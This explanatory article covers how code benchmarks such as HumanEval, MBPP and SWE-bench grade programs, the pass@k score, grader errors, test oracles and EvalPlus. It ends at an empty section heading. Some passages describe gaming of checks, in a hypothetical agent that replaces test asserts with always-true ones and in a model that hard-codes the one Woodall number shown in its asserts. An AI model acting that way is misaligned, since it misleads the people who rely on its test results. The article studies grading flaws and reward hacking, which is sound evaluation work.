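# How Code Benchmarks Grade Programs, and How Their Reference Solutions and Tests Go Wrong

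## How a programming benchmark decides that code is correct

A programming benchmark is a fixed collection of coding tasks together with software that marks the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs. The software usually marks an answer by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones, without a person reading the program. Each comparison is a test, and a program counts as correct when it passes every test for its task.

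The reference solution is the benchmark author's answer to a task, which the author uses to check the tests or to produce expected outputs. The test harness is the software that runs a submission, applies the tests and records the result. The reference solution, tests and harness together make up the grader. A test oracle is whatever determines the right output for a given input, such as a number the author typed in or a second program.

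Two benchmarks from 2021, HumanEval and MBPP, set the pattern for grading short functions. SWE-bench applied it to real software projects two years later.

### A HumanEval task from prompt to verdict

Researchers at OpenAI built HumanEval to evaluate Codex, a model they had trained on public code from GitHub. The benchmark, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has 164 Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because Codex's training data already included answers to many published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

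HumanEval/18 is a short task that can be read in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The model receives a prompt with two parts. The first is a signature, the opening line of a function named `how_many_times`, which takes two strings and returns a whole number. The second is a docstring, an English description inside the function. The function should count how many times a substring occurs in a string, including overlapping occurrences. The docstring also gives three worked examples, including one in which `aa` occurs three times in `aaaa`. The model has to write the rest of the function.

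HumanEval calls its reference solution the canonical solution. Here, it loops over each possible starting position in the string, compares the next few characters with the substring, and adds one to a counter whenever they match. The tests are four assertions, or asserts, which are lines that stop the program with an error if a stated equation is false. The table lists them, along with the results of two plausible wrong answers. One calls Python's built-in `count`, which skips overlapping matches. The other is the canonical loop with its last step missing.

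| String | Substring | Expected | Built-in `count` | Loop that stops one position early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `x` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `xyxyxyx` | `x` | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| `cacacacac` | `cac` | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| `john doe` | `john` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer with `count` fails only the third of the four tests. If the author had left that test out, a function that ignores half of the instruction would have counted as correct.

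The prompt contains the three worked examples but none of the four asserts. The asserts are hidden tests, which are used for grading but not shown to the model. Anyone can download them, though, and the dataset card on Hugging Face lists the canonical solution and the test code as fields beside the prompt.

To grade a model with the harness in OpenAI's *human eval* repository, a researcher prepares a file in which each line holds a task identifier and one completion by the model. The harness runs every completion and records "passed", "timed out" or "failed". It gives no partial credit, so the `count` answer gets the same mark as a function that crashes immediately. An earlier benchmark, APPS, had also reported the share of individual tests passed, a measure that Chen and colleagues chose not to use.

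Running code that nobody has read is a security risk, so Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a firewall. In the public version of the harness, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the code so that users would see the warning next to it before enabling it. According to the instructions, some correct programs may fail if the machine is short of memory.

### MBPP and its visible tests

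The second benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), came from Google in the same year. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) presented it as a set of 974 tasks for entry-level programmers. For each task, crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves the problem, and three asserts that the function passes. They could consult the internet, and were told to make each problem statement concrete enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions. The reference solutions are short, with a median of five lines of code. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical.

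One crowdworker therefore wrote the problem statement, reference solution and tests for a task. If that worker misunderstood the problem, the same mistake could appear in all three, and the solution would still pass the tests. Austin and colleagues confirmed that every reference solution passed its tests, but this check cannot find an error that the solution and tests share. They also reviewed part of the set by hand, found vague problem statements and odd function signatures, and produced an edited version of 426 tasks.

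MBPP's standard prompt contains the problem statement and, unlike HumanEval's, all three asserts that will decide the grade. In one task, the statement asks for a function to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The asserts require `check(73)` to be true (the reverse of 73 is 37, and twice 37 is 74) and `check(70)` and `check(23)` to be false. Here the asserts are also part of the specification, because they supply the function's name and the form of its input.

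Asserts shown in the prompt also reveal some of the expected answers. When asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), the largest model in the study wrote one that returned true only for 383, the one Woodall number in the three asserts. Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare. When they showed the model one assert instead of three, it solved only three fewer problems, which suggests that it made little use of them. Most solutions to a sample of tasks also passed harder tests. These results are for models from 2021, though, and models that make more use of their prompts could gain more from visible tests.

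A score "on MBPP" can refer to different sets of tasks. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 of the 974 tasks for testing and used most of the others for training. Some later studies use a cleaned subset, such as the 257 tasks in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026).

### Why the grader runs the code

Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words two texts share.

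`how_many_times` shows the problem with using BLEU to judge correctness. Deleting the `+ 1` that sets the end of the canonical solution's loop barely changes the text but produces the faulty function in the last column of the table. Meanwhile, `sum(string.startswith(substring, i) for i in range(len(string)))` looks quite different from the canonical solution but passes all four tests.

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval programs against the canonical solutions, then plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately for four randomly chosen tasks. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Austin and colleagues compared each task's average BLEU score with the share of programs that passed, and found little correlation. Renaming the variables in a program is enough to lower its score without changing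 what it does.

Chen and colleagues' second argument, which they thought perhaps the most convincing, was that programmers themselves judge code this way. Teams commonly require new code to pass a set of tests before they accept it, and in test-driven development they write the tests before the code.

Grading by execution is weaker than exact matching in one respect. An exact copy of a correct reference solution is correct on every input, but a program that passes four tests is known to be correct only on those four inputs. Its correctness on other inputs has to be inferred, and the reliability of that inference depends on how well the tests were chosen.

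### The pass@k score

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard score, pass@k, is therefore the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a task's tests, averaged over the tasks.

The simplest way to measure it is to draw k programs per task and note whether any passes, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of programs for each task, counted the number c that passed, and computed

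$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The lower binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n, and the upper one is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. Their ratio is the probability that k programs chosen at random all fail. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass. For k = 2 there are 45 pairs, and in 21 of them both programs fail, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533.

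A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)², which gives 0.51. This treats the two programs as if one could draw the same program twice. The difference looks harmless, but the shortcut is biased: it comes out too low on average. To see why the formula is not, let p be the model's true chance of passing on one attempt. The count c then follows a binomial distribution, and the average of the ratio simplifies:

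$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]=\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}=(1-p)^k$$

That is exactly the chance that k independent attempts all fail. If p is 0.3, the true pass@2 is 0.51. Over many repetitions with ten programs each, the formula averages 0.51 and the shortcut 0.489. The 0.533 above is the formula's result for a single sample, and three successes in ten do not establish that p is 0.3. Chen and colleagues found that the gap persists even when n is more than five times k. They used 200 programs per task and values of k up to 100. OpenAI's harness reports no pass@k when there are fewer than k programs, because no unbiased estimate exists.

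The choice of k changes what the score means. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify a working program among the hundred, which a user without tests can't do. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions produced at least one passing program in a hundred tries for 77.5% of the tasks, but when Chen and colleagues kept only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%.

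Pass@k is also a poor measure of dependability when k is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of AI systems on 507 simulated business tasks, compares pass@k with the chance that all k attempts succeed. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in twenty attempts on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all twenty averaged 17.60%. Most comparisons of coding models now use pass@1.

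### What the reference solution is for

The reference solution affects a submission's grade even though the model never receives it and the harness does not compare the submission's text with it.

A reference solution that passes the tests shows that at least one program can. Running it also checks the tests, because a mistyped expected value will normally make the reference solution fail and alert the author. Both uses assume that the reference solution is right. If it contains an error and the author adjusts the tests until it passes, the tests will enforce the error.

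In many benchmarks, the reference solution also produces the expected outputs. A person can work out four answers to `how_many_times` by hand, but not thousands. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, adds about 764 tests to each task. Its makers generated them by altering existing inputs (mutation) and by running different programs on the same input and comparing the outputs (differential testing). The reference solution is the test oracle for such inputs, so a submission counts as correct when its outputs match the reference solution's.

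The reference solution therefore also settles whatever the task description leaves open, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, the docstring for `how_many_times` has no rule for an empty substring. For the string `abc`, the canonical solution returns 4 because the loop finds an empty match at each of four positions, while the one-line alternative above returns 3. A programmer might reasonably prefer 0 or an error message. None of the four original asserts covers the case, so all these versions can pass. If someone used the canonical solution to generate a new test with these inputs, 4 would become the only answer counted as correct, although nothing in the prompt points to it.

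Some problem descriptions do specify how to handle edge cases. HumanEval/12 asks for the longest string in a list, and its docstring specifies returning the first one if there is a tie and `None`, Python's null value, if the list is empty. Tests of those cases are fair because the prompt states the required behavior.

### From single functions to repositories

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports pass@1 scores on HumanEval as high as 96.95%, or 159 of the 164 tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) names HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to rank them reliably. On MBPP, the best score in the 2025 comparison was only 62.40%. Unclear problem statements are a more likely explanation for the lower score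 than difficulty, since MBPP's problems tend to be shorter than HumanEval's.

Both benchmarks test only functions of a few lines. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from records of that work on GitHub, where users of a project file issues (bug reports or feature requests) and developers answer with pull requests (proposed changes to the code). It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue, 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, typically about 3,000 files. The model must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

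SWE-bench takes its reference solutions and tests from existing pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then split each one in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and the remaining changes became the gold patch, which is the reference solution. A gold patch changes 32.8 lines on average.

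The next step decided which tests count. For each candidate task, Jimenez and colleagues installed the old codebase, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. A comparison of the two runs yields two lists:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it. They check whether the issue is resolved, and every task has at least one.
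- PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both times. They check that a patch has not broken something that used to work.

The benchmark excluded candidates that had no test of the first kind or would not install or run, leaving 2,294 of 11,407. To grade a model, the harness applies the model's patch and the test patch to the old codebase, then runs the tests. Every test on both lists must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a patch that repairs most of a bug therefore counts as a failure, just like one that repairs nothing.

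The gold patch has more influence here than a canonical solution has in HumanEval, because it determines which tests are on the lists. A test that passed before the gold patch and failed after it belongs to neither list, so a model isn't penalized for breaking what the original developer broke. The harness also runs only the test files that the developer edited, so it can miss damage that other test files would reveal.

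Tests can also reject correct fixes, because developers write them for the change they have just made, with its particular names and messages. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduced, since even a human developer could not guess an arbitrary name. They found these tasks by looking for the errors that Python raises when a name is missing, so their filter can miss a test that expects an exact error message from the gold patch.

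When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The benchmark's maintainers report that their later system, SWE-agent, resolved 12.47%. SWE-agent was an early coding agent, a model that works in steps with tools such as a command line and a file editor. Many later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected these tasks with the help of 93 developers, who screened out unsuitable tests.

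### False passes, false fails and reward hacking

A grader can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one. The first error is called a false pass. Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and its tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A submission that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass all three tests, even though it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

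A task might ask for a list of the leap years between two given years without saying whether to include the end points. If the reference solution includes them, the expected output for 2000 and 2008 is 2000, 2004 and 2008. A submission that leaves out the end points returns only 2004 and fails, though that is an equally good reading of "between". This is a false fail, meaning that the grader marks a submission as wrong even though it does the task.

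Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task. Suppose an agent has to repair a broken leap-year function until its tests pass, and the agent can edit any file in the project. It leaves the function alone and replaces each assert in the test file with one that is always true. The harness will record a pass unless it restores the original tests before grading. This is also a false pass, but it needs a different fix from the first example. A test for the year 1900 would catch the function that checks only for divisibility by four, but adding that test would not help here because the agent could rewrite it too.

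## What tests can show in principle, and how grading errors change a score

A leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by four is wrong for three years in every 400. If a tester picked 100 years at random, there would be about a 47% chance that none of the tests revealed the error. Only a tester who remembers the rule about centuries would think to test 1900.

No finite list of tests rules out every error of this kind, because a programmer can always write a program that stores the expected output for each listed input and returns nonsense for everything else. Testing every possible input works only when there are few. A computer can check a leap-year function on all years from 1 to 9999 in an instant. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years to try them all. A function that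 takes text of any length, such as `how_many_times`, has infinitely many possible inputs.

Testers rely on the assumption that programs treat similar inputs alike, so that a test on 2023 can represent most other odd years. This assumption is reasonable for code written to solve the problem, but much less safe for code kept because it passed those particular tests.

A program can also return the right output but misbehave in other ways. An undated essay, *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, relates an argument the testing specialist Doug Hoffman made in 1998. A program that adds 2 and 2 may take ten hours to return 4, or may return it promptly but also delete a file. Nobody can list everything that ought to be true of a computer after a test, so every test checks only some of it.

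### The test oracle problem

A wrong output proves that a program is faulty, provided that the expected output is right. The difficulty of establishing the right output is called the test oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in the early 1980s in a paper on "non-testable" programs, those that people write because they don't know the answer. She argued that a full oracle is seldom attainable and that testers rely on partial ones. For example, a tester can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without calculating the right answer.

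In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey drawing on 694 publications, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare practical oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle produces false passes, and an incomplete one produces false fails. They write that, in general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete.

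A reference solution is what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, an independently produced version of the program whose outputs a tester compares with those of the program under test. Agreement between the two is good evidence only if they tend to contain different mistakes. If a model reproduces a common off-by-one error it learned from public code, its program's output will match that of a reference solution with the same error.

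A reference solution also differs from a specification, which states what any correct program must do. Suppose a task asks for the positions of any two numbers in a list that add up to 10. In the list 3, 4, 6, 7, the numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. A specification can state the requirement as a condition on the output that both pairs satisfy. A reference solution returns only one pair, and a harness that checks for equality with that pair will fail a program that returns the other.

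A tester can sometimes check a program without knowing any right answers. For example, reversing both strings should not change the result of `how_many_times`. Barr and colleagues call a rule like this, which relates several runs of one program, a metamorphic relation. This rule exposes the faulty loop that stops one position early, because the loop finds `john` once in `john doe` but does not find `nhoj` in `eod nhoj`. The rule cannot expose the error in using Python's built-in `count`, which wrongly skips overlapping matches but gives the same result for every input when both strings are reversed.

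Like all regression tests, SWE-bench's PASS_TO_PASS tests rely on the assumption that the old version of the program behaves correctly wherever the change was not supposed to affect it.

### From error rates to a score

Suppose that a grader makes both kinds of error at known rates. Let *s* be the true solve rate, the share of submissions that really do the task. Let *f* be the false-fail rate, the share of correct submissions that the grader rejects, and *p* the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect submissions that it accepts. Then

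$$\text{observed score} = s(1-f) + (1-s)p = p + s(1-f-p)$$

Suppose *f* = 0.20, *p* = 0.05, and a model solves 600 of 1,000 tasks. The grader passes 480 of the 600 correct submissions and 20 of the 400 incorrect ones, so the benchmark reports 50% instead of the true 60%. A model that solves 700 tasks gets 560 + 15 passes, or 57.5%. The 10-point gap between the models shrinks to 7.5 points because the formula multiplies every difference in *s* by 1 − *f* − *p*, which is 0.75 here. If the tasks are independent, detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about twice as many tasks.

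With these rates, a perfect model scores 80% and a model that solves nothing scores 5%. The two errors cancel at *s* = *p*/(*f* + *p*), or 20%. The grader overstates scores below that point and understates scores above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade other models' answers. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the errors cancel at 75%.

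If *f* and *p* are the same for two models, grading errors don't change which model ranks higher, as long as *f* + *p* is less than 1. If the rates differ between the models, the ranking can reverse. In the table, model A solves more tasks than model B, but the grader rejects a quarter of A's correct programs and only a tenth of B's. This could happen if A words its error messages differently from the reference solution.

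| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate | 70% | 60% |
| False-fail rate | 25% | 10% |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 5% |
| Observed score | 54% | 56% |
| Corrected with the average of the two models' error rates | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

The last two rows come from turning the formula round:

$$s = \frac{\text{observed score} - p}{1-f-p}$$

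Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the true scores in the table only if it uses each model's own rates. With rates averaged over both models, B stays ahead.

The same tests can have different error rates for different models, because *p* is an average over the programs that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have weak tests, which pass one wrong program in five, and the other half have tests that pass none. A model that errs mostly on the weakly tested tasks will have a higher false-pass rate than one that errs mostly on the others.

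*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models, though the graders were language models and the tasks were exam questions rather than code. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges placed Gemma behind, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, because they were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident error, but for one judge the 95% interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better.

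The interval was so wide because the correction divides by 1 − *f* − *p*. When that number is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score. Estimating the rates also takes work, because people have to check a sample of submissions by hand. Lee and colleagues calculate that for their 30%/10% judge and a raw score of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 hand-labeled answers, even with an unlimited test set.

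### Why repeated sampling favors false passes

Scores such as pass@100 count a task as solved if any one of many samples passes the tests, so a single wrongly accepted program is enough to earn credit. If a model cannot solve a task, and each of its samples independently has a 2% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

That calculation assumes that the samples succeed or fail independently. If the 2% instead came from 2% of tasks having tests that accept any program, while the rest had perfect tests, a hundred samples would earn no more false credit than one. Real benchmarks lie between these cases. Extra samples add the most false credit when the wrong programs vary and many tasks have tests that occasionally accept one.

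The same arithmetic applies to resampling, a way of using a model in which a system generates programs until one passes the available tests and then submits it. Here the tests serve as a verifier, meaning whatever accepts or rejects each candidate. Let *a* be the chance that a sample is correct and passes, and *b* the chance that it is wrong and passes. With up to *N* samples, the system submits a correct program with probability

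$$\frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^N\right]$$

Suppose each program a model writes has a 1% chance of being correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. Then *a*, the chance that a program is correct and passes, is 0.01, and *b*, the chance that it is wrong and passes, is 0.0198. In 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that at least one program passes and a 63% chance that at least one is correct. If the system submits the first program that passes, it has a 32% chance of submitting a correct one. More sampling can't raise that chance above *a*/(*a* + *b*), about 34%.

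Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, used the original tests as the verifier, and then ran the passing programs on the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate. Several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because GPT-4o's accuracy on one try was higher than the accuracy of the weaker model's programs that had passed the original tests.

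The experiment used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, so its rankings are a poor guide to current systems. The argument still applies wherever one model's accuracy on a single try exceeds the share of another model's passing programs that are correct. The measured rates also depend on treating the larger test sets as correct. Stroebl and colleagues note that some programs failed these tests on HumanEval/149 because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list, though the task is arguably ambiguous on this point. They expected such ambiguities to affect weak and strong models equally but did not check.

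They also found that the false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample is drawn independently. This happens because a model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers subtracted four points for each false pass and added one for each correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when they treated computing as free.

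*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of resampling have assumed an accurate verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drops this assumption and proves that, with *N* samples, false passes lower the success rate by at most *N* times the average false-pass rate. With five samples and a rate of 2%, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. Resampling with few samples therefore works almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier, but with many samples, false passes limit the success rate.

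Like a pseudo-oracle, tests can share the program's mistake, and adding more of them then helps less. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines systems that use model-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. In the experiments with a false premise, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed the rate of avoidable wrong choices on HumanEval+ and lowered it only modestly on MBPP. The study attributes this to the tests having the same error as the programs they were meant to check.

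### A formal definition of reward hacking

So far, wrong programs have passed by luck. A system that searches for high scores can find them more systematically. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a search could do harm. They compare two scores, the one that people really care about and a proxy that stands in for it, across a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

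$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here *J* is a policy's average score. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

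The definition also applies to a benchmark with two tasks whose tests each accept some wrong program. Model X submits such a program for both tasks and scores two, although it has solved neither. Model Y solves one task, fails the other and scores one. The benchmark ranks X above Y, but Y solved more tasks and should rank higher. The definition concerns only the scores, so it applies whether or not X intended to cheat.

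Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. In a finite environment, if the set includes all policies, even those that choose actions at random, a pair of scores is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, other unhackable pairs always exist. One way to prevent hacking is therefore to restrict what a system can do, and another is to limit how hard it optimizes the proxy.

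This definition describes what could happen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if no realistic search would find any of the reversals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes the same strictness but still calls it the canonical definition. Experiments are needed to show how often hacking actually occurs. In one early set that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

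*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scoring rules, which require changing what earns reward, from environments with bugs or missing restrictions, which require repairing the environment. It acknowledges that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### Formal proof as a grader

A grader can also rely on a proof instead of tests. Someone writes a specification in a logical language, the submission includes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and software called a proof checker checks each step. The proof covers every input, even when there are infinitely many and no list of tests could include them all. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as verifiers with no false passes, so by their argument, resampling against one would not hit the kind of ceiling they measured.

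A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If it defines leap years as those divisible by four, a programmer can prove the faulty function correct. A specification can also be true but too weak. If one for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a proof of partial correctness establishes only that any answer the program gives is right. A program that loops forever gives no answer and so satisfies this condition. Showing that the program finishes requires a separate proof.

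Barr and colleagues also note that most software has no formal specification. Existing specifications simplify the system they describe, so they may permit behavior that cannot occur or omit behavior that matters. Proof-based grading can raise the false-fail rate, because a correct program fails if its author, human or machine, cannot find a proof.

A formal specification also doesn't settle by itself what a vague task description meant. A natural specification for `how_many_times` defines the result as the number of positions at which the substring begins. For an empty substring and the string `abc`, that number is 4, the same debatable answer that the canonical solution gives. A program that returns 0 for this input would violate the specification, even though the prompt allows that answer.

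## Old answers run against stricter tests

One way to look for false passes is to take programs that have passed a benchmark and run them against stricter tests. Because the programs are unchanged, any change in the score must come from the grader.

### Early checks in program repair and on MBPP

Researchers in automated program repair ran into false passes years before language models could write useful code. A repair tool such as GenProg edits a faulty program repeatedly until it passes a test suite. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* describes earlier studies of the resulting patches. In 2015, Qi and colleagues reported that most of the passing patches only deleted functionality. Another group examined 84 passing patches for Java bugs and judged only 11 of them correct. Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, found that a second test suite, withheld from the tool,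 helps expose incorrect patches.

Repair tools search directly for programs that pass the tests, so one would expect many false passes. It is less obvious that a model's passing programs will often be wrong on HumanEval, where the model does not see the tests. On MBPP, where the model does see them, Austin and colleagues took 50 of the 500 test tasks and wrote extra tests designed to break weak solutions. At least one of the model's 80 samples passed the original asserts on 33 of the 50 tasks, and at least one passed the new tests as well on 29. About 12% of the solved tasks (4 of 33) therefore no longer counted as solved.

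With so few tasks, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. The count also favors the model, because a task still counts as solved if one sample is correct, no matter how many others passed only because the asserts were weak.

One of the tasks that prompted the check asks for a function, `remove_Occ`, that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from the best model deleted all occurrences instead. The first three rows of the table are MBPP's own asserts, in which the character never appears more than twice. The fourth is one of the added tests.

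| String | Character | Right answer | Deleting every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | `l` | `heo` | `heo` |
| `abcda` | `a` | `bcd` | `bcd` |
| `PHP` | `P` | `H` | `H` |
| `hellolloll` | `l` | `helollol` | `heoo` |

The program that accepts only 383 as a Woodall number is wrong in a different way. Woodall numbers have the form *n* · 2ⁿ − 1, and the program never checks for that form. An assert with any other Woodall number, such as 63, would expose the error, but only if the model had not seen the assert, since a model that copies answers from its prompt could copy that one too.

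### How EvalPlus generates tests

Writing extra tests by hand is slow. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, automated the work with a system called EvalPlus, which they used to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. It has five steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, along with an instruction to propose difficult new ones. This yields about 30 inputs per task, called seeds.
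2. A mutation program alters the seeds to produce about 1,000 more. The alterations depend on the type of data: a whole number goes up or down by one, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item. Items inside a list can change in the same way.
3. Contracts filter out invalid inputs. A contract is an assertion about the input, such as `n > 0` for a function that is defined only for positive numbers. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks.
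4. The reference solution and the model's program both run on each remaining input, and the model's program fails if its output differs.
5. An optional last step picks out a small set of tests that does nearly the same job, for users who want faster grading.

The contracts are meant to keep correct programs from being marked as failures. If a task specifies that the input is a positive number, two correct programs may handle −3 differently.

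The extra inputs exposed an error in ChatGPT's program for HumanEval/58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorted the common elements correctly but then converted the list into a set, a Python collection that does not keep its items in order. The original tests did not reveal the error because small sets of small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway. Python's standard implementation starts a set with eight slots and places a whole number according to its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore stay in order, while 8 goes into the first slot, ahead of 1. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, the program returned 8, 1, 6.

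The last step, reducing the test set, also gives some evidence about what makes a test useful. Liu and colleagues cut the average from 764 tests per task to about 16. The small set had to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full set, detect the same artificial bugs planted in that solution, and reject the same wrong programs by other models. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests, 76.2% on the full HumanEval+ and 78.0% on the small set. With tests chosen only by the branches they ran, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so those tests missed most of the errors that the full set found, even though they ran the same branches. The most useful criterion was rejecting other models' wrong programs, which gave 78.7% on its own.

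### What happened to HumanEval scores

Liu and colleagues re-graded 26 models, and nearly all of their scores fell. The largest fall in pass@100 was 28.9% of the original score. The table gives pass@1 for four of the models, all from 2023. The "fixed" columns use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, giving one fixed answer per task. The "sampled" columns average over random samples, which Liu and colleagues did not draw from GPT-4.

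| Model | HumanEval, fixed | HumanEval+, fixed | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

Under the stricter tests, GPT-4 lost 20 of the 145 tasks it had appeared to solve, and Phind-CodeLlama lost 7 of 117. GPT-4's share of false passes was more than twice as large, so the weak tests did not inflate every model's score equally.

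Liu and colleagues emphasize that the stricter tests changed the ranking of models, but this change is much less well established than the fall in scores. With fixed answers, neither of the two CodeLlama models beat ChatGPT on HumanEval, and both beat it on HumanEval+. But WizardCoder, one of the two, leads ChatGPT by only two tasks out of 164, and in the sampled columns the three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

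Liu and colleagues planned to extend MBPP in the same way, and the result was MBPP+.

### Contest problems and invalid tests

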